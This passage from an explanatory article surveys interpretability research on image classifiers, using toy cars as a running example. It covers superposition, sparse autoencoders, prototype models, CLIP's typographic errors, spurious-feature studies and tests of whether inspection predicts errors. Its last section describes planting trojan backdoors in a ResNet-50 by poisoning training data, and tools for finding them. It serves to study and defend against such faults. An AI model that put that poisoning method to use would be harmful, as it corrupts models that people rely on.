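| Toy car lying on its roof | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit suggests that a toy standing on its wheels should excite the detector about as much as a real car, as in the model that gives no weight to the road, since no input depends on size, weight or an engine. Painted windows may make no difference, because a photograph of real glass is also a pattern of dark and light pixels. The inspector would have to check whether the window unit needs reflections or a view of the seats, perhaps by drawing flat windows and measuring the unit's response.

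An upturned toy should activate the detector much less. In an informal test by abidlabs, Inception failed to recognise upside-down cars, which is consistent with this. The same network has separate paths for dogs' heads facing left and right, which join in units that respond to both. Training rewarded this arrangement because ImageNet has many dogs facing each way. Training on few upturned cars would do little to develop a path for them.

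These are predictions about one unit, and the final score for "sports car" also depends on others. The published weights are also simplified, because their calculation leaves out an intermediate step, present in many of the connections, that sets negative values to zero. But Olah and colleagues point out that statements about a circuit are easy to test, because someone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

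Researchers checked their interpretation of the curve detectors in an earlier layer in seven ways. They looked at optimised images, photographs, synthetic curves and rotated photographs. They also read the weights that build each detector and the weights that use it, then set the weights by hand and reproduced much of its behaviour. They still could not rule out that the detectors respond to something else in rare cases. This matters for toys because a detector could work as described for every ordinary photograph and also respond to shiny plastic, which hardly appears in the images the researchers examined.

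The same work also found an unexpected feature. Some early units respond to fine detail on one side of a boundary and smooth, blurry areas on the other. Olah and colleagues think these units help the network find the edges of objects when the background is out of focus. Close-ups of toys often have blurred backgrounds, so these units might also help the network distinguish a small, near object from a large, distant one, though nobody has shown that it uses them this way. An inspector who had listed concepts in advance would probably not have thought to look for these units.

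### Cars stored in dog detectors

The car feature is harder to follow in the next layer, mixed4d, because InceptionV1 has no dedicated car detector there and spreads the feature over several units that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves units. Cars and dogs rarely appear together, so the network can store both features in the same units and still separate them later.

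Suppose a layer has four units that each detect one breed of dog. A spaniel produces the activity (1, 0, 0, 0), a poodle produces (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The network stores a fifth feature, "car", as the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A unit in the next layer recovers it by multiplying each of the four values by 0.5, adding them up, subtracting 0.6 and setting negative results to zero.

| Photograph | Activity of the four units | Weighted sum | Response of the next unit |
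|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Spaniel | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Spaniel and poodle | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The network gets the right result when the picture contains a car or one dog, but it responds to two dogs of different breeds as if there were a car. Such interference is usually much weaker in a large network, because a space with many dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles. In a layer with 500 units, the dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically around 0.04, compared with 0.5 between "car" and "spaniel" here. But interference is worst when a picture combines features that rarely occurred together in training, as a shelf of toys does when a car sits between a plush dog and a plastic duck.

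Superposition also undermines the methods described so far. An optimised image for the first unit would show a spaniel, and network dissection would label the unit "dog", so an inspector looking for units involved in "car" might skip it. Reading weights becomes laborious too. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Single units are still much easier to interpret than random combinations of units, though some features, like the car in mixed4d, have no dedicated unit. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with 256 random combinations of them. This kept all the information, so a suitably adjusted network could classify images exactly as before, but the combinations matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units.

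### Separating the features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It takes the activity x of a layer and rewrites it as a list z of many more numbers, most of which are zero. It then tries to reconstruct the original activity from the list:

z = max(0, W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the direction that this feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, as Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe it, training minimises

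‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|z_i|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises large values in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

In the example with dogs, suppose the autoencoder has learned five directions, one for each breed and one for the car. It could represent the car photograph as 1 × car, or as 0.5 of each of the four breeds. Both reconstruct the activity perfectly, but the values in z add up to 1 for "car" and 2 for the four breeds, so the penalty is lower for "car". The photograph of two dogs can only be represented as spaniel plus poodle, because adding any amount of "car" would put activity in the third and fourth units.

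The autoencoder therefore distinguishes two photographs that the network's next unit fails to tell apart. This makes the activity easier to understand, but someone who read only the list "spaniel, poodle" would not predict that the network then responds as if it had detected a car. To predict that, they would also need to know how later layers use the features.

Researchers have applied the method to the part of InceptionV1 that contains the car detector. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) used a version that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features. It traced features for animals facing left and right in one layer to a feature for animal faces in the next, and from there to features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs. A similar trace through the same layers might recover the car feature from the dog detectors.

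Olson and colleagues tested the method on three vision models. In one, DINOv2, they looked for features that respond to all the ImageNet labels in a broader category, such as warships or woodwind instruments, and to nothing else. Of 491,520 autoencoder features, 479 matched a category almost perfectly, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the model's own 61,440 units. The features are more meaningful than the units by this measure, although fewer than one in a thousand matched a category.

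They also trained classifiers on the autoencoders' features instead of the models' original outputs. They had trained the autoencoders on ImageNet, so the results give some idea of how such features perform on unfamiliar images.

| Percentage correct | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, features | ImageNet-R, original | ImageNet-R, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 83.8 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
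| CLIP | 79.7 | 81.9 | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 78.3 | 27.3 | 23.2 |

For DINOv2 and CLIP, using the features slightly improved accuracy on ordinary photographs and on some of the other collections. Accuracy on ImageNet-R, which contains toys and other renditions, fell for all three models. The autoencoders may have discarded information that matters for renditions but not for photographs, or the new classifiers may have relied on features that transfer less well. Either would be a problem for a developer who trains an autoencoder on real cars and hopes to learn about toys from it. The features could describe the network's activity on real cars well but miss some of the activity a toy would cause.

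### Whether the network relies on the features

A recognisable feature may still have little effect on the label. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on a task similar to recognising cars. He trained a classifier that distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on the classifier's last convolutional layer. From the features that responded most strongly, he chose eight he could recognise, such as landing gear, cockpits and the struts between a biplane's wings.

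The layer divides each image into a 7 by 7 grid of squares. For each feature, Sharma took the 50 squares that activated it most and blurred a 3 by 3 block of squares around each one. For comparison, he blurred a random block in the same image. He also set the feature to zero everywhere in the layer, without changing the images.

| Change | Average fall in the correct label's logit | Predictions that changed |
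|---|---|---|
| Blurring the block around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random block | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Setting the feature to zero | 0.098 | 0% |

The features clearly pointed to parts of the image that mattered. But blurring a block removes everything in it, including things that other features detect, and a random block may contain more sky than aircraft. The last row is a better test of the feature itself, and the effect there was tiny. Sharma suggests that the classifier relies on many features together, so removing one makes little difference.

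This seems at odds with the scene classifier, where removing 20 units almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. The results probably differ because Bau and colleagues removed the 20 most damaging units out of 512, whereas Sharma removed one feature out of 8,192 and chose features that looked meaningful. A developer who removed a "road" feature from a car classifier and saw no effect could not conclude that the road was irrelevant, because there might be a dozen other road features that would have to be removed with it.

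Sharma's names for the features were also imprecise. The feature he described as rear landing gear sometimes responded to engines, and its 50 strongest responses were all to Boeing 737s. A feature called "wheel" in a car classifier might similarly respond only to the wheels of one type of car. A developer going by the name would expect it to respond to a toy's wheels, but it might not respond to them at all.

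### Whether the features are readable and repeatable

Sharma named his features by looking at them, which is hard to do for thousands and depends on the person looking. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, automated the judgement by testing whether a description of a feature is good enough to predict its responses. For each feature:

1. The program finds the ten images that excite the feature most and divides each into 16 squares. One model writes a caption for every square.
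2. A language model receives the captions and the feature's responses for five of these images, and guesses what the feature stands for.
3. Using that guess, the language model predicts the responses for the other five images and for five random ones.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

In tests of 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and image collection, every autoencoder reconstructed the vision model's activity well, accounting for at least 89% of its variance. But average readability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. Other common measures of an autoencoder's quality mostly disagreed with this score and with one another. A developer therefore can't assume that an autoencoder's features are understandable just because its reconstruction error is small.

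The test itself may explain some of the low scores. The captions were often generic, and a feature for a particular curve of bodywork could get a low score just because "smooth red surface" does not describe the curve, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. In a study with 16 participants, the automatic scores for 14 images had a correlation of 0.62 with the scores people achieved, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted the responses of the two features in that study, "branches" and "water", better than people did. Models that examine the images directly might do even better.

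Another difficulty is that two autoencoders trained on the same activity with different random seeds learn different features. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) measured how much this matters by training five autoencoders on each of three layers. He paired each feature in one autoencoder with the feature in another whose direction was most similar, removed each feature in a pair separately, and compared the effects on the vision model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. SigLIP, the second vision model in the table, learned by matching images with text.

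| Layer | Features per autoencoder | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

None of the pairs passed when Li used an autoencoder with random directions, so the matches were not due to chance. But two developers who inspected the same car classifier this way could get substantially different lists of features, and one list might include a shortcut that the other missed. Training several autoencoders and trusting the features that recur would help. Features that don't recur could still be important, because some autoencoders may miss a feature for something unusual in the training photographs.

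These differences arise with a single, fixed vision model, and they add to those that D'Amour and colleagues found between copies of a classifier trained with different seeds. Li also tried to name the features using photographs in which people had outlined common objects. For more than nine in ten features, no type of object accounted for at least half of the feature's activity. Many of these features may respond to parts, textures or backgrounds, which are not outlined in the photographs.

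### Models designed to be readable

Another approach is to build a classifier whose features people can read from the start. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) proposed one such design, ProtoPNet, in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies an image by comparing its parts with stored examples, called prototypes, each of which corresponds to a patch of a real training photograph. A prototype for one model of car might be its headlight or radiator grille.

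The first part of ProtoPNet is an ordinary convolutional network, which turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers. The model calculates the squared distance d² between each patch and each prototype, and converts it to a similarity:

similarity = log[ (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ]

Here ε is a very small number that prevents division by zero. A patch with d² = 0.1 has a similarity of about 2.4, and one with d² = 3 has about 0.3. The model keeps the highest similarity for each prototype, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results to get a logit for each label. During training, it repeatedly replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same label, so a person can look at the patch.

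Chen, Li and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs of birds and on Stanford Cars, which has 196 labels for makes and models of car. The model has ten prototypes per label, or 1,960 for the cars. A combination of three such networks got 91.4% of the test photographs right, close to the accuracy of ordinary networks, so making the networks readable reduced accuracy only slightly on this task.

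A developer could inspect the prototypes without any toy photographs. A prototype showing a patch of tarmac would suggest that the model relied on the road. If all ten prototypes for a label showed lamps, badges and grilles, the developer might expect a detailed scale model to get the same label as the real car. They might expect a crude wooden toy to match none of the prototypes well, though the model would still give it one of the 196 labels.

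However, the patches do not show why the model scores two things as similar. A headlight could match because of its shape, its colour or the reflection in it, and a toy might share only one of these. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) found that patches that look alike to people can get quite different similarity scores after ordinary JPEG compression. A phone photograph of a toy might therefore fail to match because of its compression.

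People also have trouble using the prototypes to spot errors. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of explanation with nearly 1,000 participants, including ProtoPNet's explanations for bird images. The explanations made participants more inclined to trust the models even when the predictions were wrong, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Participants also often disagreed with the models about which patches were similar. Someone who sees a toy's headlight next to the matching headlight of a real car may likewise find the comparison convincing, even if they didn't want the toy labelled "car".

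## Errors predicted from a model's features, and whether they occurred

Researchers can test an account of a network's features by using it to predict an error, then showing the network the image and checking the label. They have done this with several image classifiers, and many of the predicted errors they report occurred. It is harder to tell how many other predictions failed, and whether someone could have predicted the same errors without looking inside the network.

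### Baseballs, noodles and igloos

In 2019, researchers at Google and OpenAI published the activation atlas, a map of the features in one layer of InceptionV1, the network with the car detector. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through the network and recorded the layer's activity at one random position in each. A program arranged the records so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into a grid and averaged the records in each square. It then used feature visualisation to draw an image for each average. The researchers could also make an atlas for a single label, showing only the activity that supported that label.

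*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019) reports that the atlas for "great white shark" contained water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something that looked like a baseball. Carter suggests that the network confuses the red stitching on a baseball with a shark's open mouth. If so, adding a baseball to other pictures should raise their score for "great white shark". The researchers added one to a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's classification changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". When they made the baseball bigger, the classification changed to "baseball".

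One whale example is weak evidence, so the researchers tested ten additions of this kind on 1,000 photographs each. The model's label changed to the predicted one for about two in five photographs, or one in two if the researchers could pick the best corner and size for the addition. OpenAI reports that adding noodles changed the label from frying pan to wok 45% of the time, and that some of the other additions worked up to 93% of the time.

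The researchers warn that some pairs of labels suggested no error of this kind, and that some features in the atlas had no effect when tested. They don't say how many, so the two-in-five figure applies only to ten selected predictions, not to everything the atlas suggested. Some predictions also needed the atlas more than others. People might have guessed without it that the model associates noodles with a wok, but hardly anyone would guess that a baseball makes the model mistake a whale for a shark.

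Mu and Andreas (*Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, 2020) based their predictions on written descriptions of units. Network dissection labels each unit with a single concept, but Mu and Andreas let a program combine up to ten with AND, OR and NOT. For 512 units of a network that recognises scenes, this raised the average overlap (IoU) between a unit's activations and its description from 0.059 to 0.099. A unit that network dissection had labelled "bullring" responded to most kinds of sports field. Another unit, described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", seems to detect vertical rails, which nobody had marked in the images. Similarly, if a unit in a car classifier were described as "car OR pram OR shopping trolley", this would suggest that it detects wheels, and a developer could predict that a toy car would activate it.

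Some of the descriptions suggested errors the network might make. One unit that raises the score for "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's classification changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit raises the score for "swimming hole" and responds to water that is not blue. When they made the water blue, the classification changed to "grotto".

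The "grotto" error also occurred in other networks trained on the same collection of scenes, so the training images probably caused it, and someone might have predicted it from those images alone. The igloo error did not occur in the other networks, which makes it better evidence that inspecting a network can predict its errors. It also occurred fairly reliably when Mu and Andreas varied the igloo's size and position, unless the igloo was very small. However, they chose their examples by hand and give no overall success rate. As with network dissection, the descriptions can use only concepts that people have marked. They also warn that the lack of a description doesn't prove that the network ignores a concept.

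### Words written on a photograph

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It found units that respond both to a thing and to its written name. One unit responds to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks, dollar signs and the word "cheap". This suggested that writing in a picture could be enough to make the model name an object that was not there.

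To test this, they used a simple classifier that assigns ImageNet labels from CLIP's features and was right about 74.2% of the unaltered photographs. They then added a short text to each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often the answer changed to the label they expected. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives these results:

| Text in the photograph | Expected label | How the researchers found the text | Photographs that got the label |
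|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | Waste container | Looking at units | 95.4% |
| "shark" | Great white shark | Trying the names of labels | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | Looking at units | 46.5% |
| Three dollar signs | Piggy bank | Looking at units | 36.4% |

These rates are high for errors unrelated to the object in the photograph. But the researchers found "shark", "rifle", "pizza", "iPod" and several others by trying short ImageNet labels, without inspecting the model, and "shark" worked better than two of the three texts that came from units. The table also includes only texts that worked reasonably well, so it does not show how often a promising unit suggested a text that failed.

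The idea of misleading CLIP with text may not have come from looking at units either. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read, and he proposed misleading it this way once the team knew that it used text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could have guessed that "trash" would produce "waste container". The link between dollar signs and piggy banks is less obvious, and looking at the unit probably did help predict that error.

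A developer using CLIP to recognise cars could similarly predict that a toy cab with "TAXI" on its roof might score highly for "cab" because of the word, even if its shape was crude. Inspecting units one at a time would not reveal everything, however. OpenAI reports that CLIP can often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, but its researchers found no San Francisco unit or simple combination of units that explained this.

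### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

The igloo and baseball errors occurred in edited pictures. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) looked for errors in ordinary photographs, across all 1,000 ImageNet labels instead of a few chosen examples.

They inspected a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, because feature visualisation gives clearer images for such networks. The logit for a label is a weighted sum of the 2,048 units in the layer before it. Neuhaus and colleagues studied how these weighted values vary together across the training photographs for the label, and used this to split the logit into separate contributions:

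logit(x) = constant + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

One contribution to the logit for "hummingbird" might come mostly from the bird's body and another from red plastic bird feeders. As an invented example, suppose the constant is 1, and a photograph of a hummingbird at a feeder gets 4 from the bird and 5 from the feeder, for a logit of 10. The feeder alone would still give a logit of 6. If that were higher than the logit for any other label, the model would misclassify the feeder as a hummingbird.

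For each label, a researcher looked at ten contributions, each shown with an image generated to maximise it, the five training photographs where it was largest, and heat maps. The researcher marked a contribution as a shortcut if the generated image mainly showed something other than the labelled object, the photographs consistently contained that thing, and the heat maps highlighted it. This took about 45 seconds per label, or 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 shortcuts remained, affecting 233 labels. They included bird feeders for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car" and eucalyptus leaves for "koala".

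Each shortcut implies a prediction. For example, a classifier will label a photograph of the feeder without the bird "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million photographs in Open Images for such errors and collected 75 photographs for each of 100 shortcuts. They included a photograph only if two people agreed that it showed the shortcut and not the object, and at least two of four classifiers had already given it the wrong label.

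The collection therefore shows that these errors happen with real photographs and that different networks share them. It does not show how often the predictions were right, because the researchers left out any photograph of a feeder that did not fool the classifiers. To measure a success rate, they would have had to collect photographs of feeders without first checking how the classifiers labelled them.

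Classifiers that weren't used in the selection give fairer evidence. Neuhaus and colleagues measured how well each classifier's "hummingbird" score separated photographs of feeders without birds from ImageNet's photographs of hummingbirds, and did the same for the other shortcuts. The measure, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph of the real object scores higher than a randomly chosen photograph of the shortcut, so a perfect classifier would get 1. They also measured AUC after subtracting the contributions they had marked as shortcuts whenever these raised the logit. For classifiers that weren't used in the selection, they first had to find the matching contributions.

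| Classifier | Average AUC | After removing the shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| BEiT-L, first trained on a larger set | 0.921 | 0.927 |

VOLO-D5 labels 87.1% of ImageNet's photographs correctly, yet in about 12% of pairs it gave the higher score to the photograph without the object. Removing the shortcuts helped the inspected network most and reduced its accuracy on ImageNet only from 57.4% to 56.8%. This is good evidence that the contributions carried the shortcuts in that network. The other three networks improved much less, so the findings from the inspected network were only partly useful for them.

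A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training photographs labelled "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15%, so someone might have found the feeders just by looking through the photographs. But many things appear often in training photographs without becoming shortcuts, and inspecting the model helped show which could produce the label alone. For a classifier trained only on real cars, the method could reveal that an empty road is enough to produce "car". That would be a reason to expect the same answer for a toy on a play mat printed with a road. The method could not produce a contribution for toys as such, because it only describes differences among the training photographs.

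### Whether someone could have guessed without the units

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, compared their predictions with ones made without looking at units. They studied a transformer version of CLIP, in which a single unit has almost no direct effect on the output. Removing a unit reveals little as well, because other units make up for it. Instead, they calculated what each unit adds to the output by way of the later attention layers, which collect information from across the image. They call this its second-order effect. For an image I, it is approximately

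effect(I) ≈ x(I) · r + b

where r is a fixed direction, x(I) is the strength of the effect in that image and b is a constant. CLIP represents images and text in the same space, so a program can describe the direction r as a combination of words. The description of one unit includes both "yacht" and "cabriolet", for example. In general, a unit's effect is significant for fewer than 2% of images.

If two unrelated things share a unit, one of them might make CLIP more likely to report the other. Gandelsman and colleagues took pairs of labels, such as "horse" and "automobile", and found words that shared units with the wrong label. An image generator then made pictures that combined the correct object with things from that list. CLIP had to choose between the two labels. They repeated the test three times for each pair and compared the results with three other ways of choosing the words:

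- **Random units:** the same procedure with units picked at random.
- **Removal effects:** the same procedure, but with descriptions based on what changes when a unit's activity is replaced by its average.
- **Similar words:** no units at all, only the words that CLIP's text side places closest to the difference between the two labels.

The table shows the average number of pictures out of 100 that got the wrong label.

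| Picture and wrong label | Random units | Removal effects | Similar words | Second-order effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse, "automobile" | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Dog, "deer" | 0.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 22.7 |
| Bird, "frog" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Ship, "truck" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Ship, "automobile" | 1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 7.0 |

Second-order effects produced the most errors for every pair, averaging 9.7 per 100 pictures across the five pairs, compared with 2.1 for similar words. The units therefore contained useful information that the words alone did not. The advantage is clear for dogs and deer but uncertain for birds and frogs, where the standard deviations were 4.5 and 2.9.

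The predictions were still wrong about nine times out of ten. Some of those failures may have occurred because the image generator sometimes leaves out things it was asked to include, and a picture without the misleading object does not test the prediction. The comparison was also between computer programs, so it does not show whether a person who knew CLIP well could have thought of better combinations.

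### Explaining an error that has already happened

All these researchers named the error before they tested for it, although some of them kept only the successful predictions. Explaining an error afterwards is much easier. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a photograph of an astronaut that a ResNet-50 labelled "shovel". The method takes the photographs that a model gave a certain label, cuts them into pieces and finds a small set of concepts whose combinations account for the network's activity. It then estimates how much each concept affects the output and marks where that concept appears.

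For the astronaut, the two most influential concepts were "dirt" and "ski pants". Thomas Serre, one of CRAFT's developers, explains in Brown University's *New tool explains how AI 'sees' images* that people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow from a driveway. The network had probably never processed an astronaut's trousers in training, so it treated them as the most similar thing it had learned to recognise.

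This explanation is plausible, but the label was already known, and a different pair of concepts might have sounded just as convincing. It would count as a prediction if someone used it to choose new photographs, such as people in ski pants on bare soil with no shovel in view, and compared the labels with those for people in jeans on the same soil. A developer who explains why one toy got the label "car" should likewise use the explanation to choose other toys and check their labels.

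Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT helps people predict a classifier's answers on new images. They used a benchmark that Colin, Fel and colleagues had designed in 2021 with 1,150 online participants. Participants study some images along with the model's answers, and some participants also get explanations. They all then predict the model's answers for images they have not seen. The score is the accuracy of people who had explanations divided by the accuracy of those who did not, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

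It has three tasks. The first uses a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves and has a bias for participants to discover. The second uses leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. The third uses ImageNet's red foxes and kit foxes, where the model's failures are complicated. The table gives average accuracy over three sessions, with the benchmark score in brackets.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
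|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heat maps | 82.5% (1.34) | 82.6% (1.10) | 53.7% (0.90) |
| CRAFT | 94.5% (1.53) | 86.1% (1.15) | 52.2% (0.87) |

CRAFT helped people a lot when the model had a bias they could discover. But on the fox task, people who had CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who had none, and no other method clearly improved on the baseline, even though people without explanations were right only 60% of the time. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to predicting how a car model would misclassify toys, because a developer wants to know about failures that have no simple explanation.

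### Scoring a tool by how much it improves a prediction

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same standard to language models on a larger scale. Its system, CHIVE, finds unexpected behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When CHIVE renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names had evidently caused it.

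Karvonen and colleagues turned these experiments into a prediction task. A separate AI model is given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer is yes if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if by at most 15. The edits that had little effect are not easy to dismiss, because CHIVE had selected each of them as promising enough to test.

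The baseline predictor sees only the conversation and the edit. Other predictors can also use a tool that reads the model's internal activity, such as a sparse autoencoder or a system that describes the activity in ordinary language. The tool's value is its uplift, which is how much it improves the predictions. Predictors may not change the prompt or the activity themselves, because they could then run the experiment instead of predicting its result.

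None of the three tools improved the predictions overall. This held for both of the main models that Karvonen and colleagues studied, and with predictors from three different companies. The tools changed the predictors' answers, sometimes for the better, but misleading or missing information cancelled out the benefit. The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Descriptions in ordinary language stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

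The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier tests with planted faults. CRAFT showed a similar pattern, helping greatly with the biased husky classifier but not with the foxes. Inspection may work best when one strong, simple rule explains the model's behaviour, as is often the case with planted faults. A car classifier that depended heavily on the road would be a good candidate for inspection, but one that used a mixture of weak shortcuts might not be.

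Two groups have tested predictions about image classifiers against a baseline. Fel and colleagues used people as the predictors, and Gandelsman and colleagues used a word-choosing program as the baseline. Neither group recorded predictions about how a classifier trained only on real objects would classify a new kind of object, such as toys.

### An experiment with toy cars

An experiment on toy cars could combine the best parts of these studies. It would need many classifiers, because with only one, a group could predict the right answer by luck. A team could train 40 on photographs of real cars, varying the random seed and how often the cars appear on roads, and keep only classifiers with similar test scores. The experiment would then go as follows:

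1. Someone who is not making predictions photographs 200 toy cars on carpets, play mats and shelves, some of them upside down or in a child's hand. Nobody runs these photographs through the classifiers yet.
2. The team divides the inspectors at random into three groups. Everyone receives the training photographs and the test score, and can run the classifier on ordinary photographs of real cars and other scenes.
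3. One group also receives a tool for reading the classifier's features. Another receives the tool's output for a different classifier, and the last group receives no tool.
4. Before anyone mentions toys, all the inspectors write down which objects they expect the classifier to label "car" by mistake.
5. They then look at the toy photographs and record, for each one, the probability that the classifier will answer "car".
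6. The team runs the photographs through the classifiers and publishes every prediction, including the wrong ones.

The group given the wrong classifier's output is a control, because any list of features might remind people to think about wheels and roads. If this group predicted the errors as well as the group given the right output, the benefit would come from the reminder and not from knowledge of the particular network.

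A simple way to score a prediction is (p − y)², where p is the recorded probability that the classifier will answer "car", and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For example, Model A classified the toy on a carpet as "not a car" and Model B classified it as "car", although their test scores were identical. An inspector who had only the test scores could reasonably predict 0.5 for both models, scoring 0.25 each time. An inspector who had seen that Model A has a large weight on the road and Model B has none might predict 0.1 for Model A and 0.9 for Model B, scoring 0.01 each time. The uplift would be 0.24.

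The team should calculate the uplift for each classifier and compare the results across all 40, because 200 photographs run through one classifier mostly test the same few features. They should also check that the classifiers differ in how they label the toys. If all 40 labelled nearly every toy "car", anyone who knew one classifier's results could predict the others, and even an excellent tool would provide almost no uplift.

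The team would need to score the lists from step 4 separately, because they test for failures that nobody suggested to the inspectors. It would photograph every object on every list, without knowing which group had named it, and count how many the classifier labelled "car". Inspectors with the right tool would have to name more real errors than the other groups, from lists of the same length.

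## Searching for failures nobody has suspected

To find an unsuspected failure, an inspector needs test images that nobody thought to collect, and several methods can generate them. Older methods use the network's gradients to build an image that leads to a given label. Newer ones use an AI agent, which prompts another model to generate specific pictures and checks how the classifier scores them.

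### Twelve planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) remark that interpretability tools have found comparatively few previously unknown errors. They think this is partly because most tools study how a model responds to an existing dataset, and so can reveal only the effects of features in that dataset. To compare tools on errors with known causes, they planted 12 faults, which security researchers would call trojans, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

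They did this by altering a small share of the training data and training the network on it for two more passes. Four of the faults respond to a small picture pasted into the photograph. Another four respond to a change of style, in which a program repaints the whole photograph with a texture such as elephant skin. For the last four, Casper and colleagues changed only labels, about one in every 1,500, choosing photographs that already contained a certain object, such as a fork. The table shows two faults of each type.

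| Photograph | Type of fault | Wrong label | How often it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a smiley face pasted in | Patch | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Red wolf, with a strawberry pasted in | Patch | Goose | 92.0% |
| Any, repainted as elephant skin | Style | Ice cream | 100% |
| Piggy bank, repainted as jellybeans | Style | Ruler | 96.0% |
| Any that contains a fork | Object | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Any that contains a doughnut | Object | Spoonbill | 42.8% |

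The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 points. The object faults are the most realistic, because a network trained on ImageNet will associate forks with food even if nobody plants the association.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution tools on the patch faults. Each tool received photographs containing the patch and had to mark where it was. The baseline was an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Most of the tools struggled to beat it. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the score changes, did so consistently. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' results with hospital tags and stripes. The conditions were also generous, since an inspector with a photograph of the patch already has most of the answer.

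### Generating the cause of an error

Feature-synthesis tools get the network and the name of the wrong label, but no picture of the cause. Given "cicada", a tool should produce something that looks like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two of their own. Several of them look for a patch p that maximises

average over x and t of log P("cicada" | x with p pasted at t) − penalty(p)

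where x is a photograph and t a position in it. This resembles the calculation behind the toy turtle, but the aim here is a patch that a person can recognise. An adversarial patch adjusts the pixels of p directly and often looks like noise. A robust feature-level adversary instead adjusts the numbers inside an image generator, a network trained to draw realistic pictures, so the patch tends to look like an object. In one of the new tools, Casper and colleagues retrained the generator itself, so that it could produce many such patches quickly.

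For each tool, 100 people looked at ten of its images per fault and chose the cause from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the five best tools, averaged over the four faults of each type.

| Tool | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
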